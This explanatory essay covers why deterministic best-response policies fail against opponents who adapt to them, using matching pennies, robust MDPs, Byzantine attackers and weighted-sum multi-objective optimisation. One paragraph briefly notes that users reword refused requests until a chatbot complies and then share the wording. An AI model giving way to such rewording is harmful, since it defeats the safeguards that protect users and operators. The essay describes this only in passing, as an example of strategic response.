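# Why deterministic best responses give poor tradeoffs when the environment responds strategically

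## Policies, best responses and environments that respond

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. A tax office has one for choosing which returns to audit, a goalkeeper has one for facing penalties, and a trained chatbot has one for answering requests. Scoring every available action and always taking the one with the highest score is right in many settings, but it can go wrong when the policy has to balance several objectives or when other people learn what the policy is and adjust to it. In both cases, choosing at random some of the time can help. Game theory and reinforcement learning both study this problem. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take.

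The two fields use different words for many of the same things, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) matches them up. A deterministic policy, which game theorists call a pure strategy, always takes the same action in the same situation. A mixed policy, or mixed strategy, gives each action a probability and chooses at random. For example, an auditor might audit a certain kind of return with probability 0.1 and let it through with probability 0.9. The random choice can also be among whole deterministic policies. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) points out that a population can play a mixed strategy without any individual randomizing. If half the players always show heads and the other half always show tails, an opponent who meets one of them at random faces the same odds as against a single player who tosses a coin.

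### Matching pennies

The smallest game in which mixing matters is matching pennies. Two players each turn a penny to heads or tails in secret, then show it. If the pennies match, player 1 wins a dollar from player 2. If they differ, player 2 wins the dollar. Player 1's payoffs, in dollars, are:

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Player 1 shows tails | −1 | +1 |

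Player 2's payoffs are the same numbers with the signs reversed, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. Such a game is called zero-sum.

If player 2 knows which side player 1 always shows, she can show the other side and win every round. Player 1 can't fix this by choosing a side more carefully, because player 2 will know that choice too. The players also can't reach a stable pair of deterministic choices. If both show heads, player 2 gains by switching to tails. Player 1 then gains by switching to tails, player 2 by switching back to heads, and player 1 by switching back to heads, which returns them to where they started. Garrido-Merchán notes that a learning program limited to deterministic policies will repeat this cycle for as long as it trains.

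If player 1 instead tosses a fair coin to choose a side, the pennies match half the time, whichever side player 2 shows. Knowing player 1's policy doesn't help player 2, because she still doesn't know how the coin will land. Anyone who knows a deterministic policy also knows the next action, which is not true of a mixed policy.

A policy's expected payoff is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For the coin-tosser it is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, whatever player 2 does. Zero is also the value of this game. Karlin and Peres (2015) explain in *Game Theory, Alive* that, by the minimax theorem, one player can guarantee an expected gain of at least the value and the other can guarantee an expected loss of at most the value, even if each knows the other's strategy.

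Judging a mixed policy by its average payoff can account for risk, because the payoffs can reflect the player's attitude to gambling. Matching pennies has only two outcomes, so a player need only prefer a better chance of winning. With three or more outcomes, the payoffs must also reflect how willing the player is to gamble. In Osborne's example, payoffs of 10, 9 and 0 for the best, middle and worst outcomes describe a cautious person, who takes the middle outcome for certain unless a gamble between the other two offers the best one with probability above 9/10. Payoffs of 10, 1 and 0 describe a bold person, who needs a probability only above 1/10. Most of game theory assumes that players maximize expected payoffs, but real people do not always do so. In experiments with hypothetical prizes, many prefer a certain $2 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $2 million, a 10% chance of $10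 million and a 1% chance of nothing, yet prefer a 10% chance of $10 million to an 11% chance of $2 million. No set of payoffs can reproduce both choices.

### Why best-responding gives no reason to mix

A best response is a policy that scores highest against a given behaviour of the other side. Finding one means taking an argmax, which is picking the option with the highest score.

Let *q* be the probability that player 2 shows heads. Player 1's expected payoff from showing heads is

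*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−1) = 2*q* − 1,

and from showing tails it is 1 − 2*q*. If player 2 shows heads 60% of the time, heads earns player 1 an average of 0.20 dollars a round and tails loses 0.20. Suppose player 1 instead shows heads with probability *p*. The expected payoff is then

*p* × (2*q* − 1) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − 2*q*),

which is a weighted average of the payoffs from the two pure choices. An average cannot be larger than the larger of the numbers that go into it. So when *q* is above ½, player 1's best response is always heads, and any admixture of tails costs money. When *q* is below ½, it is always tails. When *q* is exactly ½, both choices earn zero and so does every mixture of them.

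Osborne concludes that in games where each player has two actions, a mixture is never the only best response. It is either worse than some deterministic policy or tied with all of them. The averaging argument extends to any number of actions, though a mixture may then tie with only some of the deterministic policies.

The fair coin is the only policy that protects player 1 against an opponent who knows the policy. Yet against an opponent who is also tossing a fair coin, player 1 scores just as well by showing heads every time. The reason to keep tossing the coin is that player 2 would otherwise notice the run of heads and start showing tails. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, mixing is called for when no pure strategy does best against every strategy the opponent might use.

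### Fixed and responding environments

A player needs to consider how player 2 would respond only if there is a player 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. The rock's weight and the hill's slope don't depend on what the kicker intends, but the person may dodge or kick back.

An environment is fixed if its behaviour does not depend on the decision-maker's policy. It is responding, or strategic, if it contains people or systems that adjust to the policy for their own ends. A fixed environment can still involve chance. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a traveller must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one carries a 10% risk of death from falling rocks, and one a 20% risk of death from cobras. If the safe bridge is a day's hard walk away, the traveller may find it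 difficult to weigh the walk against the 10% risk, but the rocks will fall at the same rate whatever the traveller decides. If a pursuer with a gun is on the far bank, the environment becomes a responding one, because she can follow any reasoning that leads the traveller to a particular bridge and go there too.

We can illustrate the difference numerically by having player 1 play matching pennies against two opponents. One is a machine that shows heads 60% of the time no matter what player 1 does. The other is a person who knows player 1's policy and best-responds to it.

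| Player 1 shows heads | Wins against the machine | Wins against the person |
|---|---|---|
| always | 60% | 0% |
| 80% of the time | 56% | 20% |
| 60% of the time | 52% | 40% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| never | 40% | 0% |

Against the machine, always showing heads is best, and any mixing lowers the win rate. Copying the machine's own 60–40 split, which people may find natural, wins just 52% of rounds. Against the person, the ranking of policies reverses, and always showing heads ties for worst.

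A responding environment can look fixed for a while. Reinforcement learning researchers often treat the other agents as part of the environment, and Garrido-Merchán observes that this is correct when the opponents' behaviour is frozen and wrong once they are learning too. Similarly, if someone measures player 2's habits on Monday and best-responds on Tuesday, even an accurate measurement may be out of date by Wednesday.

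### Who responds in practice

A penalty kick in football is close to a game of matching pennies, since the shot is more likely to go in when the goalkeeper dives the other way. Transit companies and the people who cheat them also respond to each other. *NYC Transit Fare Schemes* (Zeltser, 2026) traces fare collection in New York back to 1873 and reports that people found a way to exploit each new method. Conductors and drivers pocketed fares, and riders later exploited paper tickets, turnstiles, tokens and the MetroCard. By 1873 one horsecar company was hiring spotters, who paid their fares like any rider and then counted the passengers to check on the conductor.

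Plain-clothes ticket inspectors do similar work today, and fare dodgers share what they know about them. The Local's *Fare dodgers turn to Facebook and Twitter to avoid ticket checks* (2011) describes groups in Hamburg, Munich and Berlin that posted which train the inspectors were on and where it was heading. A spokeswoman for Munich's transport authority told reporters that inspectors changed lines and directions so often that nobody could make out a pattern. Her claim supports using a mixed policy, but she gave no figures and had good reason to play down the problem. Unpredictable rounds defeat a dodger who is looking for a pattern, but a mixed policy can't hide an action that the other side sees before it moves, and a live warning reveals where the inspector is now. The Swiss app Pendlo lets passengers report inspectors' locations, and IamExpat's *New Swiss app Pendlo tracks ticket inspectors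 on trains* reports that it had 1,590 users within weeks of its launch.

Lenders, admissions offices and benefit agencies score people by a rule, and people who know the rule change the traits it measures. Researchers call the design of rules under this pressure strategic classification. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) mentions applicants who fake savings or skills, and predicts more such behaviour as algorithms become more transparent. Applicants can also respond by saving more or learning the skill, and *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (2026) traces this distinction between faking and improving through the literature. The contest between a lender and a borrower is therefore not zero-sum, because both benefit when the borrower becomes more reliable.

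In most models of strategic classification, when a feature predicts well but is easy to fake, the institution can only give it less weight, or none. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds verification. In its model, a lender chooses a scoring rule and, for each feature that applicants can fake, a probability of detection and a penalty. Random tax audits work on the same principle, because evaders know that audits happen, and may know how often, but don't know whose return will be audited next.

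People can respond to a rule only if they anticipate it and can still change the behaviour it measures. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) therefore counts tax compliance and benefit eligibility as settings where people respond, and excludes past criminal history and medical diagnoses, which incentives can no longer change. A single scoring rule may well use features of both kinds.

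AI systems also operate in environments that respond to them. When a chatbot refuses a request, users can reword it until the chatbot complies, then share the wording that worked. People who grade a system's answers may shift their standards as they get used to how it tends to answer. Developers use such judgements to train reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training.

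### Jumps between extremes

Matching pennies is also a small example of balancing objectives. The two columns of the payoff table can be read as two objectives, player 1's payoff when the other penny shows heads and player 1's payoff when it shows tails. Always showing heads gives (+1, −1), and always showing tails gives (−1, +1). The expected payoff is *q* times the first number plus (1 − *q*) times the second. Designers who want to combine two objectives, such as a chatbot's helpfulness and its caution, into one score commonly do the same thing with weights they choose themselves, and the result is called a weighted sum.

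Suppose the designer gradually raises the weight on the first objective from 0. The argmax is tails at every weight up to 0.49 and heads at 0.51. The policy switches from one extreme to the other, even though heads was behind by only 0.04 at 0.49. The fair coin gives (0, 0), an even balance, but no weights make it the single best choice, and at exactly 0.5 it ties with every other option.

Yet (0, 0) has a better worst case than either extreme. An opponent who knows the policy can always hold player 1 to the worse of the two results, which is −1 for either deterministic policy and 0 for the coin. The question is therefore both why an argmax policy stays the same and then switches abruptly as the weights change, and why a mixture can achieve what no deterministic policy can. A designer with a single objective and a fixed environment can just take the argmax.

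## Deciding whether randomising can help

A decision-maker who randomises may choose an option they already think is worse, so they need a good reason to do it. There is a respectable argument that no such reason exists.

### The case against randomising

In Bayesian decision theory, a decision-maker assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and picks the option with the highest expected payoff. Randomising between options earns only the weighted average of their expected payoffs, so at least one of those options does as well on its own. The same is true in matching pennies against an opponent whose strategy is fixed.

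Yudkowsky (2008) concludes from this in *Worse Than Random* that if adding randomness improves an algorithm, some step of the original must have been doing worse than chance. He adds that anyone who knows which step it was can usually write a deterministic algorithm that outperforms the randomised one.

His example is a lock with a four-step combination and 20 numbers to choose from at each step, which makes 160,000 combinations. An algorithm that repeatedly enters 0-0-0-0 will almost certainly never open it. Entering random combinations takes 160,000 tries on average, but going through them in order takes only about 80,000, because it never repeats a failed combination. The improvement comes from knowing that the combination stays the same. If it changed at random every second, repeating 0-0-0-0 would work as well as anything else.

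Yudkowsky allows two exceptions. The first is when the better deterministic algorithm would take more effort to work out than the improvement is worth, and an easy random one will do. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Yudkowsky quotes in a follow-up post, thought there was always a nonrandomized method that "delivers better performance but requires more thought". The second exception is when the environment contains an intelligent adversary.

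### Decisions over time

The argument also covers long sequences of decisions. A Markov decision process (MDP) models decisions over time in which actions change the state and earn rewards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ*ᵗ*. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a proof that every discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions has a deterministic optimal policy, which does at least as well as any policy that randomises or uses the whole history.

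The proof reduces the long problem to many short ones. The value of a state, under the best policy, satisfies the Bellman equation:

value of a state = the maximum, over actions, of (expected reward + γ × expected value of the next state).

Once the values of the next states are known, choosing an action is a single decision under fixed probabilities. The averaging argument therefore applies, and the agent can take the best action in every state.

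In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent leaves a starting state by one of two actions and arrives in a good state, which pays 1, or a bad state, which pays nothing. It then returns to the start and chooses again. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability *p*, and action 2 leads there with probability 1 − *p*. If the agent picks action 1 with probability *x*, its total discounted reward is

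γ/(1 − γ²) × [*xp* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *p*)].

With γ = 0.9, the first factor is about 4.74. If *p* is 0.7, always taking action 1 earns 3.32, an even mixture earns 2.37, and always taking action 2 earns 1.42. The reward is linear in *x*, so it is highest at *x* = 0 or *x* = 1.

The theorem applies when the agent has one reward to maximise, can see which state it is in, and faces transition probabilities that do not depend on its policy. A limit on cost or risk can make randomising worthwhile even in a fixed environment, but that is a separate problem from strategic response.

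### When the belief depends on the policy

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928, and Abraham Wald later built a theory of statistical decisions on similar ideas. Their reply to the Bayesian argument is that a player who faces an opponent can't always fix a belief about what the opponent will do and then optimise against it, because the opponent's behaviour may depend on the policy the player chooses. Wald extended this to problems with no real opponent. A statistician who wants a guarantee but has no trustworthy belief about nature can plan as if nature would pick the worst case.

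Suppose someone hostile to the agent in the last example sets *p* to 0 or 1 after learning *x*. The agent then reaches the good state with probability min{*x*, 1 − *x*}. This is 0 for either deterministic policy and ½ for the even mixture, which still earns 2.37.

Here the mixture does better than either action alone. Whichever value of *p* the hostile party sets, one of the two actions leads to the good state, and the mixture takes that action half the time. If the agent commits to one action, the hostile party sets *p* so that that action doesn't lead to the good state. The averaging argument fails because the actions don't earn the same alone as they do in the mixture.

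Yudkowsky allows for this in the follow-up post, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), which endorses a version of the averaging argument on the explicit condition that the environment does not change according to the form of the algorithm, apart from its output. The two views agree if the agent chooses among mixtures and counts the environment's response to each one among its consequences. A Bayesian who is sure that the hostile party will best-respond expects 0 from always taking action 1, 0 from always taking action 2, and ½ from the even mixture, and so chooses the even mixture by the ordinary rule of maximising expected payoff.

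How often randomising matters is debatable, but it improves the standard guarantee for the weighted majority algorithm. This algorithm combines yes-or-no predictions from several forecasters, called experts. Each expert starts with a weight of 1, which the algorithm halves whenever the expert is wrong. The deterministic version chooses the side with more weight, while the randomised version chooses each side with probability proportional to its weight. If there are 16 experts and the best makes 10 mistakes, the standard proofs show that the deterministic version makes at most about 34 mistakes and the randomised version at most about 19 on average.

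Yudkowsky objects that these are worst-case limits. They allow for an adversary who can foresee deterministic predictions but not random ones, and the randomised algorithm's better limit no longer holds if the adversary gets a copy of the random numbers. A smaller limit on mistakes also doesn't prove that an algorithm makes fewer mistakes in practice. He predicts that the deterministic version will usually do better on real data, because most data do not come from an adversary.

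A deterministic prediction algorithm is reasonable for data such as photographs or weather records, but against a real adversary its disadvantage compared with a randomised version is more than an artefact of the proofs. Suppose the algorithm takes advice from two experts, one who always predicts yes and one who always predicts no. An adversary who can work out the deterministic version's next prediction can make it wrong in every one of 100 rounds, although one of the experts is wrong at most 50 times. The randomised version makes at most about 71 mistakes on average.

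### What the other side sees

Whether randomising can help against an opponent depends on what the opponent sees before acting. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies teams of agents in which an attacker has secretly taken over some members. In computer science, a "Byzantine" component is one that has failed but still appears to work. A central policy plans an action for every member, and the attacker can replace the actions of the members it controls.

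In their simplest example, an honest agent and a compromised agent each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match. The average reward that the honest agent can guarantee is:

| What the attacker sees before choosing | Deterministic policy | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | ½ |
| The probabilities | 0 | ½ |
| The actual draw | 0 | 0 |

When the attacker must choose without any information about the policy, a deterministic choice might earn 1 if the attacker guesses wrong. But it guarantees nothing, because the attacker might guess right, from habit, from a leak or by reasoning as the agent did. Choosing by coin flip protects the agent against an attacker who guesses well.

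In matching pennies, an opponent who knows the probabilities still doesn't know how the coin will land, so the guarantee remains ½. In some games, a player even gains by announcing the probabilities.

The post *Deterministic Strategies Can Be Suboptimal* gives a less obvious example. A robber who knows the player's algorithm picks two different numbers. An arbiter tosses a fair coin to decide which one to show the player, who must say whether it is the larger.

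If the robber has to pick two numbers from 1, 2 and 3, a deterministic player must give the same answer for at least two of the three, because there are only two possible answers. The robber picks those two, and the player is right half the time. The player can do better by saying "smaller" to a 1, "larger" to a 3, and tossing a coin on seeing a 2. If the robber picks 1 and 2, the player is always right about the 1 and right about the 2 half the time, so the player is right 75% of the time overall. The same holds for 2 and 3, and if the robber picks 1 and 3, the player is always right.

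The post's solution for arbitrary numbers is to say "larger" with a probability that rises with the number shown. The player's chance of being right is then above 50% for every pair, but the robber can bring it as close to 50% as he likes by picking numbers very close together.

Randomising does not improve the team's guarantee if the attacker sees the action the honest agent has drawn before replying. The attacker copies that action, and the team earns nothing. More generally, the attacker can choose the worst reply to each action, so a mixture earns the average of those worst results. The action with the best worst result does at least as well. Sun and Wang prove that some deterministic policy also gives the best guarantee over many stages if the attacker sees every planned action before replacing its part.

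Randomising would not help two perfect chess players. Each player sees the other's move before replying and nothing on the board is hidden, so in principle one can work backwards from the end of the game and find a best move in every position. But an imperfect chess program that always gives the same replies can lose the same game repeatedly to someone who has found its weakness. Varying its openings makes those losses harder to repeat.

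An opponent who sees each draw only after acting is in a much weaker position than one who sees it beforehand, because past coin tosses give no information about the next one. But an opponent who knows a computer's random-number generator and its starting value can calculate the next draw, so a policy that looks random to its designer may be fully predictable to the opponent.

### Robust decision problems

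The same question of timing comes up when there is no attacker but the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities. A hospital or a warehouse, for example, may have only limited past records to estimate them from. In a robust MDP, the designer lists the plausible transition probabilities and looks for the policy with the best worst-case result. Researchers often describe this as a game against an imaginary opponent, called nature, who picks the worst case.

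Two kinds of uncertainty differ in how freely nature can choose. In an *s-rectangular* model, nature chooses separately for each state (the *s*), but must make one choice that covers all the actions available there. In an *sa-rectangular* model, nature chooses separately for each pair of state and action. Nature therefore moves without seeing the action in the s-rectangular model, and after the action in the sa-rectangular model. Grand-Clément shows how to rewrite the s-rectangular model as a game with simultaneous moves and the sa-rectangular model as one in which the players take turns.

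One of his examples amounts to a choice between two doors. Each round, the agent tries the left door, which opens with probability *p*, or the right door, which opens with probability 1 − *p*. Getting through the left door is worth 1 and getting through the right door is worth 2. If the door stays shut the agent tries again, but each round of delay halves the value. If the agent tries the left door with probability *x*, it is guaranteed the smaller of

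2*x*/(1 + *x*) and 4(1 − *x*)/(2 − *x*).

The first is the result if nature sets *p* to 1, and the second if nature sets *p* to 0. Either deterministic policy guarantees 0, because nature shuts the door that the agent always tries. A fair coin guarantees 0.67. Nature would respond to it by shutting the more valuable right door, so the agent should try the left door more often. The best *x* is √3 − 1, or about 0.73, which guarantees 0.85.

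If nature can instead set the probability for each door separately, it shuts both, and every policy guarantees 0. In the sa-rectangular model, where nature chooses separately for each action, some deterministic policy is always optimal, because the guarantee of a mixture is the average of the guarantees of its actions. This model is usually easier to compute with, but an analyst who chooses it for that reason has already assumed that randomising can't help, and may get a guarantee that is too pessimistic, as with the doors.

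Sun and Wang's two attackers lead to the same two models. An attacker who sees the planned action produces an sa-rectangular problem, and one who doesn't see it produces an s-rectangular problem.

Even where randomising helps, it may be needed only briefly. In the earlier example with the good and bad states, suppose nature must set *p* to 0 or 1 and then leave it alone. The agent can see where its first action leads and choose correctly from then on. Taking a fixed first action guarantees 3.84 in total, and tossing a coin for the first action guarantees 4.29, so tossing the coin adds only 0.45. But if nature may also set *p* to ½, the agent learns nothing useful from the first result, and the guarantee falls back to 2.37.

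### Missing memory

An agent can also need randomness with no opponent, real or imaginary, if it can't tell which state it is in. *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* describes an agent that moves between two states that look the same. In the first state, action A loses a dollar and keeps the agent where it is, while action B wins a dollar and moves it to the other state. In the second state, the effects of A and B are swapped. (The post uses a general reward *R* instead of a dollar.) The agent has no memory and doesn't see its winnings until the end.

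An agent that always takes A may win once, but it then gets stuck in the first state and loses a dollar every turn. Always taking B fails in the same way. If the agent takes A with probability *x* on each turn, it averages −(2*x* − 1)² dollars a turn in the long run, which is −1 when *x* is 0 or 1 and 0 when *x* is ½.

This doesn't contradict the averaging argument, which applies to an agent that tosses a coin once at the start and then takes the same action forever. That agent earns the average of two bad policies. Tossing the coin again every turn does better because the agent isn't stuck with one action. But memory helps more than randomness here. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between A and B, losing at most one dollar on the first turn and winning one dollar every turn after that. Over 100 turns it earns at least $98, while tossing a coin every turn earns about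 $0 on average and a deterministic policy without memory earns at most −$98.

Commenters on the post connect it to the absent-minded driver puzzle. In the usual version, a driver comes to two identical-looking exits and can't remember at the second whether he has passed the first. Taking the first exit scores 0, taking the second scores 4, and driving past both scores 1. Always exiting scores 0 and always driving on scores 1, but driving on with probability 2/3 at each exit scores 1.33 on average.

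Identical copies of a program have a similar problem. If two copies receive the same input and win a prize only when they output different digits, a deterministic program always loses, but one that tosses a coin to choose between two digits wins half the time.

### A checklist

Past results may not show whether an environment responds. Sun and Wang construct two problems in which an attacker has so far always made the same harmless choice, so every policy has earned the full reward in both. If the attacker changes its behaviour, only one of the honest agent's two actions will still earn anything, and that action differs between the two problems. Because the records are identical, analysing them cannot reveal which action is safe. It is better to ask what the other side could see and what it would gain by responding.

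1. **Can anyone adjust to the policy, and would they want to?** If not, and there is one objective, no limit on cost or risk, and a state that the agent can observe, use the best deterministic policy.
2. **Will they see the actual choice before they act?** If so, randomising won't improve the guarantee. Hiding the choice for longer might.
3. **If they can only know or guess the probabilities, how much does mixing gain?** Compare the worst case of the best deterministic policy with the worst case of the best mixture. If one action is best whatever the other side does, there is no need to mix.
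4. **Does the agent lack memory or information?** Supply it if possible. If that is too expensive, try a policy that makes a new random choice each time.
5. **Can the random draws be kept secret, and will people accept them?** Grand-Clément points out that it may be hard to explain to practitioners in healthcare why a random-number generator is choosing between treatments.

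## Plotting the possible outcomes and varying the weights

Plotting what each policy achieves on each objective can help show how much mixing could gain. Suppose one guard has to protect two sites but can stand at only one. An attack on the guarded site does no damage. If the site is unguarded, an attack costs $3,000 at site 1 and $1,000 at site 2. The guard can also wait at a gate between the sites, but would then reach either site late, and an attack on either would cost $900. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) describes a similar game in which the defender can protect one of any number of objects each day.

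| Policy | Loss if site 1 is attacked | Loss if site 2 is attacked | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard site 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Guard site 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Wait at the gate | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If we plot the loss at site 1 on the horizontal axis and the loss at site 2 on the vertical axis, the three policies are the points (0, 1), (3, 0) and (0.9, 0.9). Lower losses are better, so the good points are towards the bottom left. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other available policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. If the guard can use only these three policies, all three are Pareto-optimal.

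Mixing adds more points. A guard who protects site 1 with probability *p*, and site 2 otherwise, has average losses of (3(1 − *p*), *p*). As *p* rises from 0 to 1, this point moves along the straight line from (3, 0) to (0, 1). Mixtures of all three policies fill in the triangle between the three points. This triangle is the points' convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. When the guard can mix, it is also the outcome set, which contains every combination of losses the available policies can produce.

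The gate lies above the line between the two extremes. The loss at site 1 plus three times the loss at site 2 is 3 everywhere on that line, but 3.6 at the gate. Some mixtures therefore beat the gate on both objectives. For example, guarding site 1 80% of the time gives (0.6, 0.8), and any other probability between 0.7 and 0.9 also beats the gate. So the gate is Pareto-optimal among deterministic policies, but not once the guard can mix. However, these are average losses, and a guard who mixes will sometimes lose the full 3. An owner who would be bankrupted by a loss of 3 might still prefer the gate, and the numbers in the table should be different for that owner.

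### Varying the weight

Suppose the designer gives the first loss a weight of *w* and the second a weight of 1 − *w*, then adds the weighted losses. The total is 1 − *w* for guarding site 1, 3*w* for guarding site 2 and 0.9 for waiting at the gate. The argmax policy chooses the option with the smallest total.

| *w* | Guard site 1 | Guard site 2 | Wait at the gate | Argmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
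| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | site 2 |
| 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.90 | site 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | tie between the sites |
| 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.90 | site 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.90 | site 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.70 | 0.90 | site 1 |

The argmax policy guards site 2 when *w* is below 1/4 and site 1 when it is above. Raising *w* from 0 to 0.24 has no effect. Raising it to 0.26 changes the losses from (3, 0) to (0, 1), and they stay there as *w* rises to 1.

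The gate is never the argmax, because the smaller of 1 − *w* and 3*w* is at most 0.75, so one of the two sites always scores better than the gate's 0.9. Yet the gate has the best worst case of the three deterministic policies. A designer who can't randomise and expects the attacker to find out where the guard is should choose the gate, but would never find it by varying the weights.

At *w* = 1/4, a guard who protects site 1 with probability *p* has a weighted loss of

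¼ × 3(1 − *p*) + ¾ × *p* = ¾,

whatever *p* is. Protecting site 1 three-quarters of the time gives (0.75, 0.75), which is the best guarantee available, but it scores the same as protecting site 1 always or never. A program that looks for the argmax here will return whichever option its tie-breaking rule happens to favour.

If *w* is the probability that the attack comes at site 1, the weighted loss is the expected loss. This holds only if the attacker's habits are fixed. Against an attacker who watches the guard, a guard who keeps updating *w* and choosing the best site for it will switch back and forth between the sites, like the players in matching pennies.

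### Why the argmax is at a corner

All the points with the same weighted loss *c* lie on a straight line,

*w* × (loss at site 1) + (1 − *w*) × (loss at site 2) = *c*,

whose slope is −*w*/(1 − *w*). Lowering *c* slides the line towards the bottom left without turning it. The last position in which it still touches the triangle gives the lowest achievable weighted loss, and a line in this position is called a supporting line. So the weight fixes the slope of the line, and the best policies are the ones where it touches.

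Changing the weight *w* is like rocking a ruler against the lower-left side of the triangle. At *w* = 0.1 the ruler has slope −1/9 and touches only (3, 0). At *w* = 0.5 it has slope −1 and touches only (0, 1). At *w* = 1/4 its slope is −1/3, which matches the edge between those corners, so it touches the whole edge. It can't touch (0.9, 0.9) from below at any angle because that point lies above the edge.

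The averaging argument leads to the same conclusion because every point in the triangle is a weighted average of the corners. Salas notes that in any linear optimisation problem, if an optimum exists and the set of options has a corner, then some corner is optimal.

The compromise can sometimes be optimal under a weighted sum. If the guard could respond faster from the gate, so that choosing the gate gave losses of (0.6, 0.6), that point would lie below the line between the extremes and form its own corner. The argmax policy would then choose the gate at every weight between 0.2 and 0.4. With equal losses at the two sites, the gate is the single best choice at some weight only if those losses are below 0.75.

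*Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) gives an example of both cases. A guinea pig runs a maze and can eat at one of four places before the experimenter takes it out. Here the numbers are amounts of food, so higher is better.

| Location | Hay | Carrot | Weights on hay at which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | above 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | below 0.4 |
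| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | none |

No single location has more of both foods than location 4. Location 4 is never chosen, but it comes closest at a weight of 0.6 on hay, where it scores 0.58 and locations 1 and 3 both score 0.60. A guinea pig that went to location 1 on 30% of runs and location 3 on the rest would average 0.72 of hay and 0.42 of carrot, which is more of both than it would get at location 4.

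The jumps also depend on the outcome set having corners. Suppose the owner has a budget for cameras and locks instead of one guard, and spends a share *x* of it on site 1. If the first dollars reduce losses the most, the losses might be 3(1 − *x*)² at site 1 and *x*² at site 2. Spending everything on one site gives the same two extremes, but the points between them form a curve that bends towards the bottom left. The best share is 3*w*/(1 + 2*w*), which is 49% at *w* = 0.24, 50% at 0.25 and 51% at 0.26. An even split gives losses of (0.75, 0.25), while tossing a coin to decide which site gets the whole budget gives (1.5, 0.5) on average. With diminishing returns like these, a deterministic compromise is better than a mixture of the extremes, and the argmax changes gradually with the weight.

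### Berge's maximum theorem

Suppose a score depends continuously on both the weight and the option chosen, and the set of options is closed and bounded and doesn't change abruptly with the weight. By Berge's maximum theorem, the best achievable score then changes continuously with the weight, but the set of options that achieve it can jump.

In the two-site example, the best weighted loss varies continuously with *w*, from 0.72 at *w* = 0.24 to 0.75 at 0.25 and 0.74 at 0.26. The best probability of guarding site 1 jumps from 0 just below *w* = 1/4 to 1 just above it, and at exactly 1/4 any probability is optimal. A designer who monitored only the weighted loss would see nothing unusual as *w* passed 1/4, although the loss from an attack on site 1 had dropped from 3 to 0 and the loss from an attack on site 2 had risen from 0 to 1.

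The theorem does limit how the set of best options can change. In the version that Salas proves, this set is "upper semicontinuous". Roughly, if the best options approach a particular option as the weight approaches a certain value, then that option is among the best at that value. Other options may also be best there, as all the mixtures are at *w* = 1/4, and may stop being best immediately afterwards. If there is only ever one best option, it must change continuously with the weight, as the share of the camera budget does. *Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets* (2013) extends the theorem to some problems with unbounded options.

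A tie makes no difference to the person choosing, but it can matter a great deal to someone else. In an example from Salas, a leader picks a number *x*, and a follower then picks *y* between 0 and 1 to make −*xy* as small as possible. The follower's best response is 0 if *x* is negative, 1 if *x* is positive, and any number from 0 to 1 if *x* is 0. The leader wants |*x*| + *y* to be small. Choosing *x* = 0 gives a total of 0 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour, and 1 if the follower breaks it the other way. A leader who expects the worst should pick a slightly negative number, such as −0.01, which gives a total of 0.01. This leader has no best choice, because a negative number closer to 0 always does better.

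### What weighted sums can find

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains policies on several rewards at once, usually by combining the rewards into a weighted sum, training a policy on that sum, and repeating with other weights. Grand-Clément describes weighted sums as by far the most popular way of combining objectives in such problems. They are convenient because a weighted sum of rewards is an ordinary reward, so any standard algorithm can maximise it.

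How much of the outcome set this method can find depends on whether policies can randomise. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, showed that if they can, the set of achievable results is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, proved that it is also a polytope, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners. A policy is therefore Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. If policies must be deterministic, every policy the method finds is still Pareto-optimal among deterministic policies, but the method can miss other Pareto-optimal policies, as it misses the gate.

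The weights have to be positive because a bad result on an objective with a weight of 0 doesn't affect the weighted total. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, one action earns 0.8 on the first objective and 0.7 on the second, and another earns 0.8 and 0.2. The second action is worse, but the two tie when all the weight is on the first objective.

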